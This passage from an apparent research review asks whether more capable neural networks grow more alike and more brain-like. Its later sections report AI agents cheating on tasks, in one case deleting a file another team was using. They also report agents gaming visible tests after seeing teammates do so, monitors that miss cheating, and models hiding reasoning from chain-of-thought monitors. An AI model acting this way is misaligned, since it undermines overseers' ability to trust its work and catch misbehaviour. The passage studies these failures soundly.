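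In 2014 Yamins and colleagues reported that networks trained to recognize objects predicted IT responses well, and better than a network trained directly to predict the neurons. Later studies, which *STSBench* summarizes, found that early layers best predicted V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and later layers best predicted V4 and IT. Across networks, ImageNet accuracy correlated at 0.92 with how well a network predicted IT, although the relationship was weaker among the best networks. These results were strong evidence for the convergence reading, since nobody had trained the networks to resemble a brain.

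### More accurate networks, worse predictions

The tendency for more accurate networks to predict neurons better did not last. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) tested 135 networks on recordings from 95 neurons in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of two monkeys, and found that predictions got worse as ImageNet accuracy rose. A small network with 74.3 percent accuracy predicted the neurons as well as a much larger one with 84.9 percent. Each monkey saw only 14 pictures, but the researchers found the same decline in 104 networks on three public sets of IT recordings.

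In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) put the turning point at about 70 percent accuracy, where the best networks explained roughly half the variation in IT responses. They then examined several hundred networks from a public library, of which 111 matched human accuracy at recognizing objects and four exceeded it. EVA-02, one of those four, dates from 2023 but predicted IT responses no better than MobileNetV3, from 2019. The trend lines follow the best predictors at each level of accuracy, so they don't imply that every improvement makes a network less like a brain. But on the convergence reading, we would still expect EVA-02 to predict IT responses clearly better than MobileNetV3.

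The likely reason is that very accurate networks use cues that primates don't. In an online game, people marked the parts of a picture that helped them recognize the object. Researchers compared these marks with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. Agreement rose with accuracy at first, then dropped steeply as networks began to use backgrounds and even watermarks.

In the 2023 study, Linsley and colleagues also trained six networks with an extra penalty for relying on different parts of the picture than people do. These networks predicted IT better than any of the others. Their architectures were ordinary, so the mismatch with IT seems to come more from what networks have to learn than from their design. Because the penalty is part of the task, the result supports the idea that the task shapes the internals. However, learning to recognize objects accurately was evidently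 not enough to produce this match.

The networks in these surveys differed in data, design and training all at once. Gokce and Schrimpf instead trained more than 600 networks under controlled conditions, varying the architecture, the size and the number of pictures per category. They measured how well each network predicted neurons in four visual areas, and how closely its confusions between objects matched those of primates. If C is the computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations, the fitted curves are

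$$\text{behavioural match}=1-1.4\,C^{-0.06}\qquad\text{neural match}=0.48-0.55\,C^{-0.16}$$

The table shows what these formulas give for different amounts of computation.

| Operations used in training | Behavioural match | Neural match |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.48 |

With scale, the networks' mistakes keep getting more like a primate's, but their activations soon stop getting much better at predicting its neurons' responses. We would expect this under the irrelevance reading if the convergence reading were false. However, the behavioural limit of 1 is extrapolated far beyond the networks that Gokce and Schrimpf trained, and the neural average hides differences between areas, since IT gained much more from scale than the early areas V1 and V2.

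Networks with different architectures, including those that learned without labels, levelled off at about the same neural score. They may still differ from one another, because two networks can fail to match the brain in different ways.

### Scans of human brains

Results from people are more favourable to convergence. Most come from functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. In *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were better at predicting both the scans of people viewing photographs and one another's representations. In some late visual areas, the typical network reached about 60 percent of the noise ceiling. The researchers first reduced every representation to 300 dimensions, so differences in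 width can't explain the trend.

The more accurate networks also had a lower local intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which an input's near neighbours spread out. This fits the hypothesis that capable networks learn simpler representations, but it is only a correlation.

Shen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.53 between accuracy and similarity to the brain across 594 image networks. Accuracy therefore accounts for a little over a quarter of the variation in similarity.

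A controlled experiment suggests that model size alone adds little to the resemblance between models and brains. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) compared four sizes of the vision model DINOv3, all trained the same way on the same 1.7 billion pictures. As the number of parameters rose from 21 million to 1.1 billion, the average correlation with the brain scans rose from 0.096 to 0.107, and most of the gain was in higher brain areas. Models trained on ordinary photographs matched the brain better than those trained on satellite or microscope images. In a still larger version, the correlation reached half its final value after about 2 percent of training.

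The scans and the electrode recordings may disagree because each voxel combines the activity of many neurons. A network could match that coarse pattern without matching individual neurons, much as image and text models share broad groupings but not fine detail. But the studies also differ in species, pictures and networks, so this explanation is tentative.

### Language models and the brain

To compare language models with brains, researchers usually scan people while they read or listen to a story, and give the same text to a model. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies published since 2023, most of which fitted linear maps from the models' internal activations to the scans. In several of the studies, larger models predicted the scans better. One found that each doubling of model size improved the predictions by about the same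 amount.

Some of this improvement may come from width, because a wider layer gives the linear map more inputs. Lin and colleagues tested this by comparing trained models with untrained copies of the same design and width, counting only what each trained model could predict beyond its untrained copy. By this measure, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed.

Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words, roughly a child's exposure to language, matched the brain nearly as well as models trained on billions. More training made the models better at predicting text but no more like the brain. The models seem to learn most of what they share with the brain long before they reach full capability.

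Huh and colleagues' multitask hypothesis implies that training on a broader range of tasks should also improve the match with brains. One study of 25 models found that training on many kinds of instructions improved the match by an average of 6 percent, but another found no significant benefit after controlling for model size. López-Cardona and colleagues count the evidence as support for the Platonic hypothesis. That seems generous, because much of the effect of size may come from width.

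Shen and colleagues found a much stronger correlation when they compared 36 language models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters with human brains. The models' similarity to the brain had a correlation of 0.89 with their performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, though similarity rose more slowly as performance improved. The people in the scanner looked at photographs while the models read captions of them, so the study did not test how brains process language. The similarity score was CKA, whose chance level rises with network width, and the more capable models tended to be larger, which may have inflated the correlation.

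### Inputs that look the same to one network

Prediction scores measure what a network's activations contain, but two networks can also differ in what they discard. For example, a unit that adds two brightness values gives the same result for 3 and 4 as for 7 and 0. Feather and colleagues used this loss of information to construct model metamers, artificial inputs that produce almost the same activations in a chosen layer as a natural picture or sound.

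Each metamer began as random noise, which was repeatedly adjusted, with the network's weights fixed, until its activations in a chosen layer nearly matched those for the natural input. Later layers receive only what that layer passes on, so their activations matched too, and the network gave the metamer the same label as the original. If the network discards the same information as people, people should also recognize the metamer as the same kind of object.

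People sorting the images into 16 categories could usually recognize metamers from early layers, but did little better than guessing with metamers from the last layers. This was true of all ten standard image networks in the first experiments, including five trained on larger datasets. Networks trained to recognize speech and image networks trained without labels gave similar results. Three of the image networks had ranked among the top four on a benchmark for predicting visual cortex, so a good score on that test doesn't rule out large differences between networks and people in what they ignore.

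Other networks also mostly failed to recognize a standard network's late metamers. Feather and colleagues conclude that networks have idiosyncratic invariances, meaning that each ignores some differences between inputs that other networks and people do not. Networks can therefore agree on natural pictures but differ on unusual inputs. This is evidence against complete convergence, even among networks that do the same task well.

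Some of these invariances are avoidable. Adversarial training teaches a network to correctly label pictures with tiny changes designed to fool it. Networks trained this way had late metamers that were more recognizable to both people and other networks, though still less so than natural pictures. Adversarial training adds requirements to the task, so this result fits the idea that more requirements leave fewer solutions. But among adversarially trained networks, those that were harder to fool did not have significantly more recognizable metamers.

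People might also have individual invariances, but nobody can test this directly because constructing metamers requires access to all the activations at some stage of processing.

Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, extended the method to vision transformers and newer convolutional networks. Metamers made from the late layers of a single network were still unrecognizable. They also made metamers for several networks at once, by switching between the networks as they adjusted the image. With four convolutional networks, these were recognizable even when made from late layers. Matching several networks seems to remove what is peculiar to each and keep what they share.

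The same procedure did not produce recognizable images for four standard transformers. The images for adversarially trained transformers looked natural, but classifiers often failed to recognize them. So the newer architecture did not bring more human-like invariances. But all these networks learned from ImageNet, so the experiment doesn't test whether much broader training would help.

### What a good fit can hide

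A linear map with thousands of adjustable weights can match very different systems to each other. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) compared 47 vision models with scans of ten people watching short videos. Models with quite different designs and training scored practically the same. In almost every brain region, the best models predicted a person's responses at least as well as another person's brain did. Taken at face value, this would mean the models are as similar to a brain as other brains are.

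Höfling and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter test. Suppose one person's V4 predicts another person's V4 well, V2 somewhat less well and a motion-sensitive area poorly. A model layer that corresponds to V4 should show the same pattern of strong and weak matches, as well as a high score for V4. They compared these patterns using RSA, which doesn't require fitting a mapping between the two systems. The patterns were very consistent from person to person, but even top-ranked models often failed to reproduce them.

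Yamins and Nayebi reply that flexible fitting can't explain why early layers match early brain areas and late layers match late ones. This is a reasonable point, but a network can fit the brain without this order. *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations* (St-Yves, Allen and colleagues, 2023) reports this result for networks trained directly on scans of areas V1 to V4. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* describes networks that were trained only on brain scans and predict new responses about as well as the best task-trained networks. Networks with different kinds of internals can therefore predict brain responses well.

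A flexible map can make unlike systems look alike, which weakens the early evidence for convergence. It weakens the evidence for the reversal less, because the most accurate networks fit inferior temporal (IT) cortex worse even with such a map.

### Whether ImageNet is the brain's task

Another reply is that the reversal comes from a narrow benchmark. The contravariance principle concerns systems that solve the same task, and monkey brains did not evolve to sort internet photographs into a thousand categories. Going from 70 to 90 percent accuracy on ImageNet makes the network's task harder, but if the extra accuracy comes from backgrounds and watermarks, the network is meeting requirements that the brain never faced. The network and the brain could then grow less alike even if each is tightly constrained by its own task.

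If so, networks trained on something closer to natural vision should do better. V-JEPA 2, which learns by filling in missing parts of videos, had the highest overall scores in Höfling and colleagues' comparison, though several quite different models came close. *Future Video Generation Better Aligns with the Human Visual Cortex* (2026) also reports the best match in video models trained without labels. Gokce and Schrimpf's results fit too, since training on varied photographs improved the neural match but training on handwritten digits hardly helped.

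Broader data has not always helped, however. Linsley, Feng and Serre found that neither the diversity of the training data nor the number of parameters explained differences in how well the more accurate networks they studied predicted responses in inferior temporal cortex (IT).

Like Anderson's rational analysis, the reply could also be used to explain away every failure, because anyone who finds a mismatch can say that the network was trained on the wrong task. To test the reply properly, researchers would have to specify the brain's task in advance, train networks to do it increasingly well, and check whether the match with individual neurons keeps improving.

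## Whether behaviour still depends on internals in capable models

In Gokce and Schrimpf's experiments, the models' behaviour kept getting more primate-like after their match with neurons had levelled off, as we would expect on the irrelevance reading. On that reading, capable networks with the same task should behave almost alike, and looking inside one of them should help less and less in predicting its behaviour.

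In the earlier notation, the first prediction is that H(B|T), the uncertainty about a network's behaviour given its task, becomes small. This also limits the second prediction, because complete knowledge of the internals removes all uncertainty about behaviour, so the most anyone can gain by examining the internals is H(B|T).

Since correct answers are a weak test of either prediction, the most useful evidence comes from mistakes and from tasks with many acceptable outputs.

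### Shared mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied language models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same option on questions both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
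| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models agreed more often when they came from the same company, had the same base architecture, or were similar in size. When Kim and colleagues controlled for these factors, more accurate models still agreed more on their mistakes. On Helm, their fitted equation predicts 60 percent agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74 percent if both are one standard deviation more accurate. On Hugging Face, agreement rises only from about 40 to 45 percent. The Hugging Face estimate is better controlled, because many models on Helm are proprietary and their developers don't always disclose architecture and size.

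Models from different companies can also be connected. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 picked the same wrong option on 99.87 percent of the questions that both missed, although neither company has announced a link. Separately developed models would be unlikely to agree so closely, so these two probably have a common origin. If undisclosed links are more common among strong models, they account for part of the trend.

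Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend with a score called CAPA, which corrects for accuracy. Suppose two models are each right on 80 percent of four-option questions, and their mistakes are independent. Both will be right on 64 percent of the questions, and they will pick the same wrong option on another 1.3 percent, so they should agree on about 65 percent by chance. CAPA measures how far they exceed that level:

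$$\text{CAPA}=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here c_obs is the observed agreement and c_exp is the chance level. If the two models agree on 80 percent of the questions, they score about 0.42. Two models that are each right half the time have a chance level of only 33 percent, so they would get the same score by agreeing on about 62 percent. (The full version uses the probabilities that the models give to all the options, rather than only their top choices.)

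Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. Average CAPA rose strongly with accuracy on both a broad knowledge test and a set of reasoning problems. The trend also appeared within individual subjects.

However, more accurate models fail fewer questions, and those they still fail may be unusual. Some may have a mistake in the answer key. Suppose a test has 1,000 four-option questions, 20 of which have the wrong option marked as correct, and every model gives the true answer to those 20. Two weak models also both fail the same 200 sound questions, and by chance they pick the same wrong option on a third of them. They therefore agree on about 87 of the 220 questions they both fail, or 39 percent. Two strong models both fail only 20 sound questions and pick the same wrong option at the same rate, so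 they agree on about 27 of 40, or 67 percent. Agreement is higher only because the questions with a wrong answer key make up a larger share of the failures.

Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty alone probably doesn't explain their trend. But a question with a faulty answer key isn't necessarily hard, so this check doesn't rule out the problem in the example.

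Models still shared many mistakes in the 2026 test *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, picking the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average when they answered incorrectly. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent, but this does not show that different models know different things. If each question had four options, at least one of 15 people guessing at random would be right 98.7 percent of the time.

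Such mistakes most likely come from the training text. If many websites repeat the same misconception, many models will learn it, and someone who had read those websites could predict the mistake without examining any model. This is much stronger evidence for the irrelevance reading than for convergence. Goel and colleagues cite an argument that similar mistakes indicate similar mechanisms, but Usama and Chang found that paired models' internals were slightly less alike on problems where the models gave the same answer.

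### Identifying the author of a text

Open-ended prompts give models many more ways to differ than multiple-choice tests do. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same open-ended prompts to 2024 versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek, and collected 11,000 responses from each. They then trained a classifier to identify which model had written a response. On responses it had not seen, the classifier was right 97.1 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

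Much of the difference was in vocabulary. ChatGPT often used "certainly" and "overall", while Claude often used "according to" and "based on". The classifier was still right 88.9 percent of the time when Sun and colleagues trained and tested it on responses with the words in random order. Content also mattered, since accuracy was 91.8 percent after another model translated the responses into Chinese and 58.1 percent after it summarized them.

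A high score doesn't mean the differences are large. One habitual phrase would be enough to tell two models apart even if they gave identical advice.

Sun and colleagues also investigated where the habits come from. They trained two different networks, Llama and Gemma, on the same ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5 to 59.8 percent, where guessing would give 50. They then trained two copies of a third network, Qwen, one on Llama's responses and the other on Gemma's. A classifier could tell these copies apart 98.9 percent of the time, although they had started with the same weights.

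Most of the difference in style therefore seems to come from the last stage of training, which is part of the task. Someone who knew what text a company had used at that stage could predict much of its model's style without examining its internals. The gap between 59.8 and 50 percent could reflect differences between Llama's and Gemma's internals, but their earlier training also differed.

The experiments give little sign that style becomes more uniform with capability. In the Qwen2.5 family, a classifier told apart the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models 77 percent of the time, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models 63 percent of the time, and the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models 85 percent of the time.

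### How often models cheat

Models also differ in more serious ways than a preference for "certainly". Gray Swan, an AI security company, tests language models as agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* records how often an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The table combines the tracker's figures with others that Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

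| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Astra, Fable 5.2 and Neon are among the most capable models available to the public, and their rates differ by up to a factor of ten. A few runs could change the ranking near the top of the table, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. But the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent is far too large to be due to chance.

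These models faced the same test, but they were not trained on the same task, because each company uses its own training data and objectives. The pattern suggests that training explains much of the difference. OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models with the lowest rates, and OpenAI's two models in the table are only 0.3 points apart. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1 percent in Opus 5 to 4.1 percent in Opus 5.5. Differences in internals unrelated to training could also contribute, but Gray Swan's comparison can't detect them because no two of the models had the same training.

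How often a model cheats also depends heavily on the situation. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents shared a record of their work. When the record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated. After seeing that a teammate had cheated and got away with it, 94 percent did. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

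Reading a teammate's submission doesn't change a model's weights, so the same internals can produce very different rates of cheating. To predict whether an agent will cheat, it may be more useful to know what it has just read than which model it is.

Measured rates may also be low because some cheating went unnoticed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to search agents' recorded reasoning and actions for broken rules. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the figures as lower bounds because this monitor can miss cases.

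### Equal scores from different seeds

To separate the effect of a model's internals from the effect of its task, researchers need models trained on the same task. In 2019 McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the random seed for this last stage of training. On ordinary test sentences, their accuracies were all between 83.6 and 84.8 percent.

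The researchers then tested the copies on sentence pairs that their training had not prepared them for. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent. The copies all had the same task, so nobody could have predicted from it which would do better.

In 2020 D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in image recognition, medical imaging and other areas. They called it underspecification, meaning that the training task does not determine which of many equally accurate solutions a network learns. The differences between these solutions show up only in conditions the network has not adapted to, as with Simon's overloaded bridge.

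BERT is very small by current standards, and more capable models may vary less between training runs. Fehlauer and colleagues found that different runs of the larger Pythia models made more similar predictions, but they tested only ordinary text and models of up to 410 million parameters. In Huang and colleagues' recurrent networks, harder tasks made errors on longer sequences more similar across networks, but stronger feature learning made them less similar. Training a leading model from scratch with many seeds would be extremely expensive, and nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

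Training on much of the internet should help, because it includes many sentences in which swapping the subject and the object changes the meaning. The example of the doctor and the lawyer would then no longer be unfamiliar. But the differences between copies could simply move to rarer inputs. In that case, a test that used only common inputs would show the copies behaving alike, whether or not their internals were alike.

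### Forecasts from the task alone

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy et al., 2023) showed that one can predict some of a language model's mistakes without looking at its internals. The researchers reasoned that a model trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is likely text, even on problems where likelihood should make no difference.

One test used a simple cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places, so a shift of one turns "cat" into "dbu". Reversing the shift works equally well for any message, but GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of messages when the hidden text was a likely sequence of words and only 13 percent when it was an unlikely one.

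This approach resembles Anderson's rational analysis of memory. It is a fair test of the irrelevance reading because it predicts where the model will fail.

The following year the same researchers tested o1, an OpenAI model trained further to work through problems before answering. It did much better than earlier models but was still more accurate when the answer was a likely piece of text. Both results make sense, because o1's training rewarded correct solutions as well as likely words. However, if forecasters revise their description of the task for each new model, their method becomes hard to refute, like Anderson's.

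These forecasts concern averages. They predict that GPT-4 will decode likely messages more often than unlikely ones, but not which likely messages it will get wrong. They also can't distinguish between two copies with the same training, as a forecaster would have needed to do for the 100 copies of BERT.

Greater capability can also make a model's answers harder to predict from the task, because the forecaster has to work out what the task requires, and a very capable model may be better at this than the forecaster. Anyone can predict that a strong chess program will beat them, but to predict all its moves they would have to be able to play as well as it does. As models become more capable than the people forecasting them, it may become easier to predict that a model will succeed but harder to predict the steps it will take.

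### Forecasts from the internals

In 2025, Victoria Li and colleagues tested whether looking inside a network helps predict how it will handle unfamiliar inputs. They trained hundreds of small transformers on an artificial classification task whose examples fitted more than one rule. For instance, a string of brackets might be valid because every bracket closes in the proper order, or because it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. If every training example satisfies both conditions or neither, a network can learn either rule and get a perfect score.

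On new inputs that did separate the rules, different networks followed different rules. Li and colleagues could often predict which rule a network would follow from its attention patterns on familiar inputs. If attention followed the nested structure of the input, the network was likely to use the rule based on nesting. Internals therefore improved the forecast, because the networks all had the same task and a forecast based on the task alone would have been the same for all of them.

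In some networks, removing the attention patterns left the rule intact, yet the patterns still helped to predict behaviour. A feature can therefore help to predict behaviour without being part of the mechanism that produces it, perhaps because both result from the same training.

Jing Huang and colleagues, also in 2025, found that features with a known causal role were the most reliable predictors of whether a language model would answer correctly, on tasks that included manipulating symbols and recalling facts. One of their methods checks whether the internal variables that normally lead to the right answer are playing that role on a particular input. The other predicts correctness from the values of those variables. On unfamiliar kinds of input, both were more accurate than methods that used internal features without regard to what those features cause.

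The two results are compatible because they answer different questions. Li and colleagues compared many networks, so anything that correlated with a network's rule was useful. Huang and colleagues predicted individual answers, where it matters whether the mechanism works on that input. Neither study compares weaker models with stronger ones. Li and colleagues' networks were also much smaller than any commercial model, and the contravariance principle predicts many different solutions to such an easy task.

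### Reasoning that stays inside

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text to look for signs of misbehaviour. Lindsey (2026) argues in *Interpretability team priorities update* that reading this text may become less effective as models improve, because they can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

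If we count written reasoning as part of behaviour, this is close to what Simon described, since the more capable model's behaviour reveals less about its internals. In the earlier notation, information moves from H(B|T) back to H(I|B,T). But this doesn't mean the internals matter less. Suppose two agents finish a task correctly, and one has also worked out, without writing it down, how to fool the checker. Their outputs so far are the same, but a forecaster would still want to know which agent is which before giving them another task.

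Lindsey concludes that developers need monitors that read a model's activations directly, but does not measure how well such monitors predict behaviour. Anthropic already uses some tools of this kind, but its interpretability team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. A monitor might detect hidden reasoning in one model and miss it in the next, even if each model's internals were enough to predict its behaviour.

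No study seems to have measured whether knowledge of internals adds less to forecasts of behaviour as models become more capable. The work on shared mistakes suggests it might add less for multiple-choice questions, because the answers of accurate models leave less to explain. Lindsey's concern suggests it might add more for rare misbehaviour, because the written reasoning that once helped forecasters may be disappearing. Both could be true, since training may determine a model's answers to exam questions much more tightly than its willingness to deceive a checker.
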